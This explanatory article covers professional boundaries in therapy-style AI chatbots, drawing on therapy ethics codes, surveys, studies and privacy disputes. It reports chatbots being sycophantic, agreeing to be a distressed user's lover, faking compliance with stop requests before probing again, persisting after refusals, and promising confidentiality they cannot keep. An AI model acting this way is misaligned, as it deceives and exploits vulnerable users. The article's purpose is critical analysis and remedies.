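# Boundaries of professional conduct in therapy-style AI chatbots

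## Therapy-style chatbots and the idea of a professional boundary

A therapy-style chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for mental-health support, whether or not its maker built or sold it for that purpose. Professional boundaries limit what human therapists may do or ask, and what relationships they may have with the people they help. Codes of ethics set out these limits, and licensing boards and courts enforce them. Software has fewer such rules, and they are newer. Some chatbots ask personal questions that users find intrusive, continue with a subject after being asked to drop it, or agree to play the lover of someone who came for help. Judging such conduct requires an understanding of what boundaries are for in therapy and why chatbots behave as they do.

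### Three kinds of system

Some of these chatbots are apps built for mental health. Older ones, such as Woebot and Wysa, began mainly as decision trees, in which a person wrote the questions and branches in advance and the user's answer selected the next line. Newer ones generate their replies with a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. In the first randomised trial of one of these, Dartmouth College's Therabot, users' symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* (2026) counted some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. The privacy policy of one, OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, says the app offers no diagnosis or treatment. Several US states now forbid apps to call their chatbots therapists. Smaller apps often run on a model from OpenAI or another large developer, so a therapy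 app and a general assistant may use the same model.

A companion app is sold as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, had more than ten million users by 2023. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companion apps from general-purpose assistants by their aim, which is to cultivate a lasting emotional bond using memory, an avatar and a personality that the user can adjust. According to the paper, companions often act as friends, therapists or romantic partners, but a human therapist could not be all three to one patient.

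Most emotional support from chatbots seems to come from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots for this purpose. About 87% used ChatGPT, 2.5% Replika and under 1% Character.AI, a companion service with many invented personas. The sample is not representative and probably misses many users of companion apps, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, newspapers and lectures, and the average respondent was 45. Among 73 students in the same study, a quarter used Snapchat's My AI, which hardly anyone in the older group used.

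Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from under 3% to about a third, and much of the spread comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults reported ever using them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to look for information. Among adults under 30, one in five had used them for emotional support. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, counted social interaction as well as emotional support and companionship. It found that 33% of a representative UK sample had used AI for at least one of these purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

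Other surveys leave out people who do not use AI, which raises the percentage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that 31% of regular users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a similar share among adults who use generative AI, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress, for whom boundaries matter most.

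The figures for young people conflict. The Washington Times (2026) reported a RAND Corporation study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England in which the figure was 2.7%. The studies covered different countries and age ranges, and their wording may also matter. The American study counted help sought when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes conversations about an ordinary bad day that many teenagers would not call mental-health support.

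It is also unclear how often a professional is involved alongside the chatbot. Nearly all the English students who used chatbots also had help from friends, family or services. KFF Health News cites a poll in which nearly 60% of American adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

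### What boundaries are for

In psychotherapy, a boundary is the edge of proper professional behaviour. In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), the American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard gave clinicians a question for finding that edge: "Is this what a therapist does?" They treat the therapist's role as the essential boundary issue, then discuss boundaries of time, place, money, gifts, clothing, language, self-disclosure and physical contact. A chatbot has no clothing or consulting room, but it can take on a role, charge a fee, use a pet name and talk about "itself". A therapy session ends at a set hour, and Gutheil and Gabbard observe that many patients find this reassuring because the painful part will stop. Chatbots, however, are always available, and 63% of the Belgian students gave this as a reason for using one.

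Therapists keep these limits partly because people come to therapy in distress, and some have a history of abuse. Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, in *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (2003), warn that familiarity with the role of victim makes such patients more likely to be victimized again. Patients also confide in therapists, who say little about their own lives so that patients don't end up looking after them. The therapist has power too, because a patient who believes the therapist can heal them will find it hard to question what the therapist does. The same paper opens with a psychiatrist who bought a silver service appraised at $1,600 from a patient for $200, one of a string of deals with her in a period that ended with the patient's bankruptcy.

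Vulnerability and one-sided disclosure readily apply to chatbots. The software has no private life to disclose, though it can invent one, and users may confide more in it than they would in a person. Vince Lahey, an Arizona man who likes these products, told KFF Health News that he shares more secrets with them than with his therapist. It is harder to say who holds power. A chatbot has no licence or professional standing and does not benefit from a patient's money, but the company behind it does. The founder of one app, Wellness AI, recalled an investor's advice not to rule out advertising, because users' data was the most valuable thing about such an app.

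Gutheil and Gabbard's best-known distinction is between boundary crossings and boundary violations. A crossing is a departure from usual practice that may be harmless or even helpful, while a violation harms or exploits the patient. Their later paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), describes a patient who arrives with the news that her son has died and reaches out to embrace her therapist, who accepts the embrace. The embrace is a crossing, and refusing it would probably have devastated her. A therapist who asks a patient to collect the dry cleaning commits a violation by using the patient to run errands.

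The same act can be acceptable or harmful depending on the context. Driving a patient home in a blizzard is easier to justify in a prairie town than in a city with a subway. It also matters whether the therapist and patient can discuss the act afterwards, because a boundary crossing they can discuss is often useful.

Kroll (2001) argues that psychiatry has expanded the boundary concept unnecessarily, and by 1998 Gutheil and Gabbard were themselves complaining of an overreaction. They describe a case manager, employed to give practical help, who went with a patient to appointments and brought the patient's family to the beach along with her own. After a complaint, the regulating board held her to the standard of a psychoanalyst, though no evidence of harm or exploitation emerged. Holding a general-purpose assistant to every rule of psychoanalysis may be the same mistake. For example, a chatbot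 that talks about football with a nervous user has probably done nothing wrong. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who did the same with a 19-year-old who found it hard to talk.

### The user's limit and the professional limit

Who can permit a departure from a boundary is a separate question from whether the departure does harm. A user's limit is something the user has said they do not want asked, discussed or done, and only the user can lift it. A professional limit is something the helper must not do even if the person asks for it.

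Therapists observe both the rules of their profession and limits set by individual patients. Gutheil and Gabbard describe an analyst from Vienna who, out of politeness, helped a patient off with her coat. She stiffened, and when he asked what was wrong, she mumbled that she was not used to men doing this. He did not do it again. Helping her broke no rule of his profession, and he could have resumed it if she had later told him that she no longer minded.

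At the other extreme, sex with a patient is never acceptable. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* explains that because patients answer to no professional code, keeping the boundary is always the clinician's job, and a clinician must refuse a violation even when the patient requests, demands or initiates it. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* also calls this responsibility "asymmetric".

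An invented exchange shows how a chatbot can breach either limit. A woman writes that she has slept badly since her father's funeral and wants help with sleep, but does not want to talk about him. The chatbot gives sensible advice about bedtimes and then asks, "What was your relationship with your father like?" This breaches her limit. Many therapists would ask the same question, and it is wrong here only because she had ruled out the subject. If she writes the next evening that she now wants to talk about him, the question becomes a good one.

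A week later she tells the chatbot that nobody else understands her, and asks it to be her partner and promise never to leave. It replies, "I'm yours. I love you too." This reply breaches a professional boundary for a system in the role of a therapist, even though she asked for it and is glad of it.

The two breaches require opposite fixes. A model must comply more with what the user says to respect the user's limit, and less to keep a professional limit. A model trained only to please would drop the subject of the father, but it would also accept the love affair. Training it to follow a therapeutic method whatever the user says might lead it to decline the affair but keep asking about the father.

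A romance between a user and a chatbot is harder to judge on a companion app than on an app built for mental health. The user of a companion app may have paid for a partner and never asked for help, in which case it is doubtful that the rule against therapists having romances with clients applies at all. But people in distress use companion apps too, and one long conversation can include both romance and a request for help.

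### What shapes a chatbot's conduct

A chatbot built on a language model generates each reply piece by piece, without a script, as a continuation of all the text in front of it. The reply depends on how the model's maker trained it, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any stored memories.

Once a model has learned to continue text, its maker trains it further on judgements of quality. In the basic method, people, or sometimes a model, compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and training then makes replies like it more likely. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 25% of the conversations where people asked Claude for relationship advice. The company then had Claude write pairs of replies to invented scenarios, while a separate copy of the model graded them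 against the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. Anthropic adds that many things change between models, so it cannot credit the drop to this training alone. Training on such judgements also teaches a model whatever else the graders happen to favour, including things nobody intended to teach.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Anthropic publishes these prompts, including old versions, a practice Willison (2026) approves of. When Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm,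 Anthropic dealt with the problem largely by changing the system prompt. But those changes do not reach other companies' products. A therapy app that runs on Claude through the programming interface has only the instructions that its own developer writes.

The model processes the conversation history again before each reply. That history includes any limit the user set earlier, at least until the conversation becomes too long for the model to process in full, but it also includes everything the chatbot has already done. Anthropic tested newer models by giving them real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. The company compares this to "steering a ship that's already moving", because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation and a bad start made it harder to change course.

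A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Products add memory by saving notes or old chats and giving them to the model later. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 mentions settings for searching past chats and for generating a memory from them. On companion apps, memory is part of the appeal. The saved notes may include what a user confided at a bad moment but omit the user's request never to mention it again.

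### Where a closing question could come from

Some chatbots end nearly every reply with a question. When someone is discussing their troubles, each question invites them to disclose more and makes it a little more awkward to leave. Old scripted apps end replies with questions because their decision trees need an answer to select the next branch. The reason language models do it is only partly understood.

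The system prompt is the one route that needs no guesswork, because a developer can write "end every reply with a question" and a current model will mostly comply. Outsiders cannot tell which companies do this, since many keep their prompts private. Anthropic's published prompts discourage it. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes a 2025 version that describes Claude as not always asking questions and trying to avoid more than one per reply. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, a third-party comparison, Anthropic added an instruction in April 2026 that Claude should not try to "elicit another turn" when a user is ready to finish. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* records a further instruction not to end a reply by offering to look up something the user has already asked for.

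Training on ratings is probably the most common source of the closing question, but that is an inference. If graders even slightly prefer replies that end with a show of interest, training will spread the closing question to every kind of conversation without anyone deciding that it should. The prompts offer some indirect support for this. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) treats certain lines in them as quick fixes for habits left by training, such as overuse of the word "honestly". The line about questions looks like another such fix, since a company has little reason to restrain a habit that its model does not have. Models may also pick up the habit from counselling dialogues in their training text, or some companies may deliberately train for longer conversations, but both explanations are guesses.

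The conversation history is more likely to reinforce the habit of ending replies with a question than to start it. After ten such replies, an eleventh is the consistent continuation. Anthropic's ship comparison makes this plausible, though the company was testing sycophancy, not questions. Memory seems the least likely cause. It would mostly affect what the chatbot asks, as when it opens a new session by asking how yesterday's talk with a sister went.

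A developer could separate these causes fairly easily by running the same model with an empty system prompt, in fresh conversations, with memory switched off. If the questions persist, they come from training; otherwise, the developer can restore the prompt, the history and the memory one at a time to see which brings them back. The cause affects who can fix the problem. A company that rents its model can quickly rewrite the prompt, but a habit from training may persist despite the new instructions, and removing it through further training is usually up to the model's maker.

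## When a personal question is intrusive

Someone who turns to a chatbot for emotional support can expect some personal questions, as they would from a therapist. A personal question is intrusive if the chatbot does not need the answer to help the user, or if it goes deeper into a subject than the user has chosen to go. Considering what happens to the answer afterwards can also help to identify an intrusive question.

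### Need, depth and use

The need test depends on what the user asked for, which may be much less than what would do them good. A woman who wants help wording a text to her estranged brother will get a better draft if the chatbot knows what she hopes the text will achieve, but it probably doesn't need to know whether their mother had a favourite. As a practical check, the chatbot doesn't need to ask a question if no likely answer would change its next reply.

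The depth test starts from what the user has volunteered. Raising a subject invites questions about it only to the depth the user has already gone. A man who mentions his divorce to explain why he is moving house has invited little discussion of it beyond the fact that it happened. A chatbot could reasonably ask about his new flat, but a question about sex during the marriage would be intrusive. A fixed list of forbidden subjects could not replace this test, because people differ, partly by culture, in how much they expect to disclose.

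The use test judges a personal question by how the answer is used, so it concerns the company more than the conversation. An answer may improve the chatbot's next reply and then go to an advertiser, and that sharing does nothing for the user. Users usually cannot see this from the chat. The model has no information about it either, because it only generates the question and the company decides where the answer goes.

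A therapist's exploratory question can be legitimate even if it looks intrusive at first. "What happened in your family when someone got angry?" seems to fail the need test, because the therapist does not yet know whether the answer will matter. But the client has agreed to work that helps through exploration. The therapist can also see a client stiffen and back off, as the Viennese analyst did after the episode with the coat, and has a duty to keep the answer confidential.

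A user who writes "help me understand why I always pick the same kind of man" has invited questions about earlier relationships, while someone who wanted a bedtime routine has not. In a text conversation, the chatbot can't see a user stiffen at an intrusive question, so the only warnings are short answers, changes of subject and plain refusals.

Danger to a person's life can justify a question about risk, such as whether they have thoughts of suicide, even when it is more personal than anything they have chosen to share.

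Companies also ask questions to record details such as date of birth, medication and previous therapy. An app may need some of these answers, for instance to keep children out or to match a customer with a therapist. But users get an intake form before they have said anything, so they have had no chance to show how personal they want the conversation to be, and they often can't continue without answering. The same question can serve both to help the user and to fill in a record, so it can be necessary and suit the depth the user has chosen, yet still be intrusive because of how the company uses the answer.

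### Four questions about panic on a train

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose assistant that he has been having panic attacks on the train to work, and asks how to get through tomorrow's journey.

When a user says he has attacks while travelling, "How long do they usually last?" is a good question for the chatbot to ask. If they pass within ten minutes, he can plan to sit one out, and if they last the whole journey, he may want to know where he can get off. He raised the attacks himself, and their length is no more private than what he has already said.

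The question "Were you abused as a child?" fails on both need and depth. The chatbot can advise the user about tomorrow's train without knowing the answer, and nothing he wrote relates to the subject. A therapist who had been treating him for months might reasonably ask it, with time set aside to deal with what followed. Here, if the answer is yes, he has to deal with it late at night, with a train to catch in the morning.

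"Did something happen around the time they started?" is borderline. The answer could change the advice, because telling him to board as usual might be a mistake if he fainted on that train or someone attacked him there. But he asked about one journey, and the question invites him to report any misfortune from that year. A narrower version, "Did something happen on the train?", gets most of the useful information. The chatbot can also explain why it is asking and say that a yes or no is enough. Asking once in that form seems acceptable, but repeating the broad version after a vague reply is prying. If he had written that he wanted to understand where the attacks came from, even the broad version would have been part of the help.

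A chatbot has good reason to ask an anxious user "Are you taking any medication?", since some medicines can cause anxiety and so can stopping others. The question probably isn't too personal either, because the user has already brought up a health problem. Whether it is intrusive then depends on what the company does with his answer. He loses nothing if the company uses it only to produce the reply, but if the company also passes it to advertisers, he has told strangers about his health without meaning to.

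### What therapists' codes require

The clearest professional rule on asking comes from the American Counseling Association, whose *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) lets counsellors request private information from clients only when it benefits the counselling. The draft revision that the association put online in spring 2026, also titled *ACA Code of Ethics*, keeps the rule that counsellors ask "only when it is beneficial to the counseling process". The association planned to put the final text to its governing board in autumn 2026 and to cover artificial intelligence in separate guidelines that it can change more quickly, according to *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) by NBCC, the US board that certifies counsellors.

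"Beneficial" is a looser word than "needed", but this does little harm in counselling. The client has agreed to a process and questions must benefit that process, so counsellors can't ask them out of curiosity. Someone who asks a chatbot for sleep tips hasn't agreed to a process like this. Almost any private detail might benefit somebody's self-understanding, so a chatbot that followed only the counsellors' wording could ask nearly anything. Requiring its questions to relate to the help the user asked for prevents this and keeps the purpose of the rule.

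Standard 4.04 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, "Minimizing Intrusions on Privacy", limits what psychologists pass on to others rather than what they ask. Their reports and consultations may include only information "germane to the purpose for which the communication is made". They may discuss confidential information only for appropriate scientific or professional purposes, and only with people clearly concerned with the matter.

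A psychologist assessing whether an employee is fit to return to work would breach the standard by mentioning, in the report to the employer, an abortion that has no bearing on the job. Asking about the abortion out of curiosity and telling nobody would not breach the standard, though the question might violate other duties, such as the duty to avoid harm.

Neither code binds a software company, but the counsellors' rule supports the need test and the psychologists' standard supports the use test. Neither provision covers how deep the client has chosen to go. The counselling draft comes closest, with its instruction to respect "differing views toward disclosure of information" and to keep discussing with clients how, when and with whom to share it. Otherwise, clients depend on the therapist's tact.

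### Too few questions and too many

The most careful comparison of chatbots with therapists found that the chatbots asked too few questions. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote two scenarios, each a series of five or six messages from an imaginary client. One client is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other describes depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists replied to each message as if texting a real person. The researchers gave the same messages to the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots: the general-purpose assistants GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the companion apps Replika, Pi, Character.AI and Chai. Two raters labelled the techniques in each reply, using a standard list of therapeutic interventions.

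On average, the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also wrote more, about 1,415 words compared with 393, so they asked for detail roughly once every 400 words, while the therapists asked roughly once every 60.

The therapists also read transcripts from three of the chatbots without knowing which was which, and most of them noticed the missing questions. One, reading Pi's replies about the girlfriend, said the client might have met her last night or three years ago. Another objected that Pi had very little information when it described her reaction as "anger and threats". In the other scenario, half the therapists were uneasy that chatbots had used the label "social anxiety" after only two messages.

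The study is small, and its chatbots are two and a half years old. Its design also limits what we can learn from it about intrusion. The client's messages were fixed in advance, so the chatbot's questions could not affect them, and there was nobody to feel pried upon or decline to answer. The label for elaboration covered requests for information about something specific to the client's problem, and most such questions pass the need test. A chatbot could therefore score low on elaboration and still ask many unnecessary questions.

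Some users complain that chatbots ask too many questions. Slingshot AI has written rules on emotional depth for Ash, its mental health app, but one user, in an App Store review headed "Decent but Still Not Human", finds it intrusive that Ash "ends every comment with questions designed to dig deeper". The reviewer adds that someone who only wants to talk can feel "over analyzed or pathologized".

This is one person's view, and two other reviewers on the same page praise the questions. One of them, who says they are a trained counsellor, found that Ash "asked the right questions and stayed on track". A handful of reviews is too few to tell how common either reaction is, but it is enough to show that users can react in opposite ways to the same app's questions, as one would expect if it is up to each user how deep the questions go.

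Complaints about intrusive questions are older than the current models. Zhang and colleagues collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and March 2023. They note that companion apps like Replika often start conversations and ask probing questions to gather information and become more personalised, but they did not count those questions. The privacy violations they did count, 4.1% of the harmful cases, involved behaviour that suggested spying, as when Replika seemed to know a nickname or a choice of clothes that the user had never mentioned. Users also chose which excerpts to post. The study is useful as history, but mainly for the motive it describes. A question asked to personalise a product may serve the user, the company or both.

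These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can ask too little about a person's circumstances and too much about their inner life. Questions about circumstances collect facts that would change the advice, such as how long the couple have been together or whether the client depends on his parents for money. Digging questions prompt the user to share more feelings about whatever they just said. "What does that bring up for you?" fits almost any message, so a model can produce it without using any details of the case. The Ash reviewer complained both that the app forgot information it already had and that it kept digging. A chatbot would make similar mistakes with the user on the train if it wrote four paragraphs about breathing and then asked "What do you think the panic is trying to tell you?" without ever asking how long the journey is.

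Scholich and colleagues recommend that developers make chatbots used for therapy give less advice and ask more questions. But if a developer simply rewards the number of questions, the model can most easily raise that number by asking prying ones. It would be better to reward questions whose answers change the model's reply. A developer could measure this by supplying several different answers to a question the model has asked and comparing the replies. If the replies hardly change, the model did not need to ask.

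### Where the answers go

No such measurement would have caught what happened at BetterHelp, which sells online sessions with human therapists, not a chatbot. Its questionnaire for new customers included questions about whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. A service that matches people with therapists has good reason to ask these questions, but BetterHelp misused the answers.

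In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that BetterHelp had promised to use customers' questionnaire answers only for limited purposes, such as providing counselling, but then gave information from the questionnaire, along with email and IP addresses, to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp used the fact that customers had been in therapy before to help Facebook find similar people to show its advertisements to. The FTC's order, final in July 2023, bars the company from sharing health data for advertising and required it to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds to customers. BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing.

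What the company did afterwards made those questions unacceptable, so better wording could not have fixed them. An auditor who read only the questionnaire, or only a chatbot's transcripts, would have found nothing wrong.

The dispute over Character.AI is about what happens to users' answers when the company that collected them fails. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. These included users' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In some of the chats, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. Each chat came with the user's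 profile, IP address and any risk score the company had given them.

Many of these users had reason to think that nobody else would read what they wrote. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found a similar assurance from a Character.AI chatbot, which called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. The Trustee called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous". A language model can generate a promise of secrecy but has no control over the records, so the promise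 doesn't help the user judge whether a question passes the use test, and it makes them more likely to answer.

Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer of users' chats, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). An early version of the deal, worth $10 million, depended on a court order letting the chats move without asking users again, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Forty-two attorneys general objected that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on the sale of personal data. By the end of November, the court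 had ordered an ombudsman to review any sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

The American Counseling Association's draft requires counsellors to get written permission before transferring records to a third party, with certain exceptions. It also has them appoint a custodian for their records in case they stop practising, fall ill or die. A client can therefore have some idea where their answers will be in five years. But a chatbot's question that passed the use test when the user answered it can fail later if the company changes hands.

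The sale has since changed. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer, and says the new owner will keep the service running and receive the chats so that users keep their characters and histories. Many users would be upset to lose them, so this is a fair reason to transfer the chats, but the company could still ask each user first. The terms now exclude the accounts and data of under-18s, which meets the most urgent objection. For adults, the statement cites the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" but gives no limits on how the buyer may use old conversations. The sale still needs court approval. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company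 expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

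## Requests to stop, and what it takes to honour one

Any chatbot that asks personal questions will sometimes go too far, and the user can tell it to stop. A stop request is a message asking the chatbot to drop a topic, stop a behaviour, pause, or end the conversation. Persistence means carrying on after such a request, or returning to the matter later when the user has not raised it.

### Five things a user may ask to stop

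How a chatbot should honour a stop request depends on what the user wants to stop, and it usually has to keep honouring the request beyond its next reply. A risk to life can override parts of the table below, but most stop requests involve no such risk.

| What the user wants to stop | At once | Later in the session | In later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic: "I don't want to talk about my father" | Leave it, without a last question about it | Don't raise it, even indirectly | Keep a note of the limit and wait for the user to reopen the topic |
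| A manner of speaking: "Don't call me sweetheart" | Change it in the same reply | Keep to the change, however long the conversation gets | Apply it from the first message |
| A line of questions: "Stop asking how that makes me feel" | Ask no more of them, but go on helping | Work with what the user volunteers | Leave them out until the user invites them |
| The session: "I need to stop here" | Say a short goodbye that asks nothing | Send no follow-up | Let the user choose where to start |
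| All future contact: "Don't message me again" | Confirm, and cancel any scheduled messages | Send nothing | Answer if the user comes back, but leave reminders off |

Requests to stop are often vague. "Drop it" could refer to the last question or to the whole subject. The chatbot should assume the wider meaning for the moment, because the user can easily correct it if that's wrong, whereas with the narrower reading it may raise the unwelcome subject again. But someone who wants no more questions usually still wants help. If the chatbot lacks a fact, it can give advice for both cases instead of asking, such as what to try if the user drinks coffee in the evening and what to try if they don't.

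A request to stop is harder to honour in later sessions, because that depends on what the product has saved. If an app saves what a woman said about her father but not her request to leave him out of it, the next session may well start with a question about him. Saving neither would be better. To honour her limit, the app has to store a note that names the subject, so the note should be short, and she should be able to read and delete it. A chatbot without memory can truthfully write "I won't bring it up again in this chat", but it can't promise never to mention him again.

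The model writes a chatbot's replies, but another part of the app usually schedules notifications, so a chatbot can agree to a request for no further contact and a reminder can still arrive the next morning. Some designers favour unprompted messages. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) recommends that chatbots engage users proactively, and Therabot, according to Refractor's *AI in Health*, started conversations by asking trial participants about their mood. Someone too depressed to open an app may welcome these messages, but the chatbot needs a way to switch them off, or should at least tell the user where to do so.

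### One request and three replies

Suppose a woman who has slept badly since her father's funeral asks a mental health chatbot for help. She mentions that he died in hospital, and the chatbot asks what his last days were like. She writes, "I don't want to talk about the hospital. Can we go back to the sleep thing?"

If a user asks to stop talking about a painful time and the chatbot replies, "I know it's painful, but talking about those days could help you sleep. What do you remember most?", it is persisting. This is rude, but the user can at least see that it has refused her request.

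The chatbot might instead reply, "Of course, we'll leave the hospital there. You set the pace. What makes it so hard to talk about?" This is false compliance, in which the chatbot agrees to a request and then ignores it. She may find this harder to object to than an open refusal, because the chatbot has just agreed with her and she now has to ask again. In subtler cases, the chatbot might move from the hospital to the funeral, remark that avoiding the subject must take a lot of energy, or wait three turns and try again.

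A reply that complies could be: "OK, back to sleep. You said you wake around four. If you're still awake after twenty minutes or so, get up and sit somewhere dim until you feel sleepy." It acknowledges the request in one word because a long apology would keep the hospital in the conversation.

A chatbot can also comply too broadly, for instance by refusing to discuss her father at all or by ending the chat and recommending a grief counsellor. If she writes the next evening that she sees the ward whenever she shuts her eyes, she has reopened the subject. The chatbot can then discuss what she sees without returning to its question about his last days.

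### Refusal in therapy

Therapists work under a similar rule, because clients who have consented can still refuse. Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, clients may choose whether to enter a counselling relationship and whether to stay in it, and consent is "an ongoing part of the counseling process". They can refuse any service or change of method, and the counsellor must explain the likely consequences. Even a client sent by a court may refuse counselling, and the counsellor then tries to discuss the consequences with them.

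Under a code of ethics for human service professionals, reproduced in an online book's *Appendix B*, clients may withdraw consent at any time "except where denied by court order". Hardly anyone uses a chatbot under a court order, so a chatbot has less reason than a human helper to continue after someone asks to stop.

These provisions concern services and methods, and none of them covers a client who will discuss her sleep but not the hospital. Still, if consent has to continue throughout the process, it is hard to see why a client could end a session but not decline a subject. The duty to explain consequences also applies to chatbots in a small way. If a user won't name his medication, the chatbot can tell him once that without the name it can't judge whether the tablets affect his sleep. Saying this once gives him information without asking for anything, but repeating it would be persistence.

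Motivational interviewing includes guidance on responding to a refusal. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this counselling method for people who are unsure about changing, such as heavy drinkers. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it and may come to believe those arguments. The counsellor therefore avoids arguing, acknowledges the reluctance, stresses that the choice is the client's, and asks permission before offering information. Miller and Rollnick first called this "rolling with resistance", but later dropped the word "resistance", partly because it blames the client for what may be a reaction to the counsellor.

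A chatbot can follow the advice not to argue, but it should be careful with the rest of the method, which aims to keep a conversation about change going. For example, "It sounds as though the hospital is still very raw" is good reflective listening when a client is unsure whether to talk about the hospital, but if she has already asked to drop the subject, saying this brings it up again.

Therapists may object that good treatment often returns to what a client avoids. Avoidance can prolong a fear, and in exposure therapy the client deliberately faces the feared thing in manageable steps. A therapist who let a man with panic attacks avoid all mention of trains would probably not help him much.

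But the man has agreed to a treatment that he knows will involve trains. His therapist asks before raising them again, accepts a refusal on the day, and has the time and training to deal with how he reacts. An app with a structured exposure programme could meet some of these conditions if it explained the programme first. A stop request would still end that day's exercise, but the app could offer it again next time because he had signed up for the programme.

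A general-purpose assistant has no such agreement with a user who asked it for sleep tips. If it raises the hospital again because facing grief is healthy, it is giving her a treatment she never accepted. It could ask users at the start whether they want reminders about subjects they have put aside. Users who say yes are making an exception to any limits they set later, and they can withdraw it.

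### The stop rule in Ash's prompt

Slingshot AI has written much of this into the system prompt for its app Ash. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) print excerpts from the prompt in *SAGE*. Three of the four authors work at Slingshot.

When a user says something like "I don't want to talk about this", "can we pause" or "this is too much", Ash must not acknowledge the boundary and then ask another probing question in the same message. The reply should contain only the acknowledgement and, if needed, "What would you like to talk about instead?" Ash also must not turn to another emotionally heavy topic, and may return to the original one only if the user raises it again. This rule forbids the false compliance in the hospital example, and it is stricter than the practice of therapists who offer to return to a subject.

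Another rule lets the user decide how deep the conversation goes, however many sessions they have had. If someone brings a practical problem, Ash should offer practical help until the user connects it to something emotional: "The user should always be the one to open the next layer." The prompt also bans phrases such as "Underneath that..." and "The real fear is...". When a user complains that the dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that the user's life feels out of control.

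The stop rule has gaps. It treats a request to pause much like a request to change the subject, but someone who wants a pause may not want to talk at all. The published excerpts don't cover notifications. The ban on reopening a topic can last into the next session only if Ash's memory includes the user's request.

Zhu and colleagues say the resulting prompt includes fixes for faults found in Ash's own conversations. This suggests that Ash had been acknowledging limits and then probing, though they do not report how often. A user complained of much the same probing in an App Store review quoted earlier.

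### Eight rounds of live testing

Several AI agents, not staff at Slingshot, wrote these rules through an automated search called SAGE. The agents read conversations from the current version of Ash, look for recurring faults, check how common each one is, and write new system prompts to fix them. Clinicians review every new prompt before it reaches users. They could reject a prompt, but they edited none during the eight rounds.

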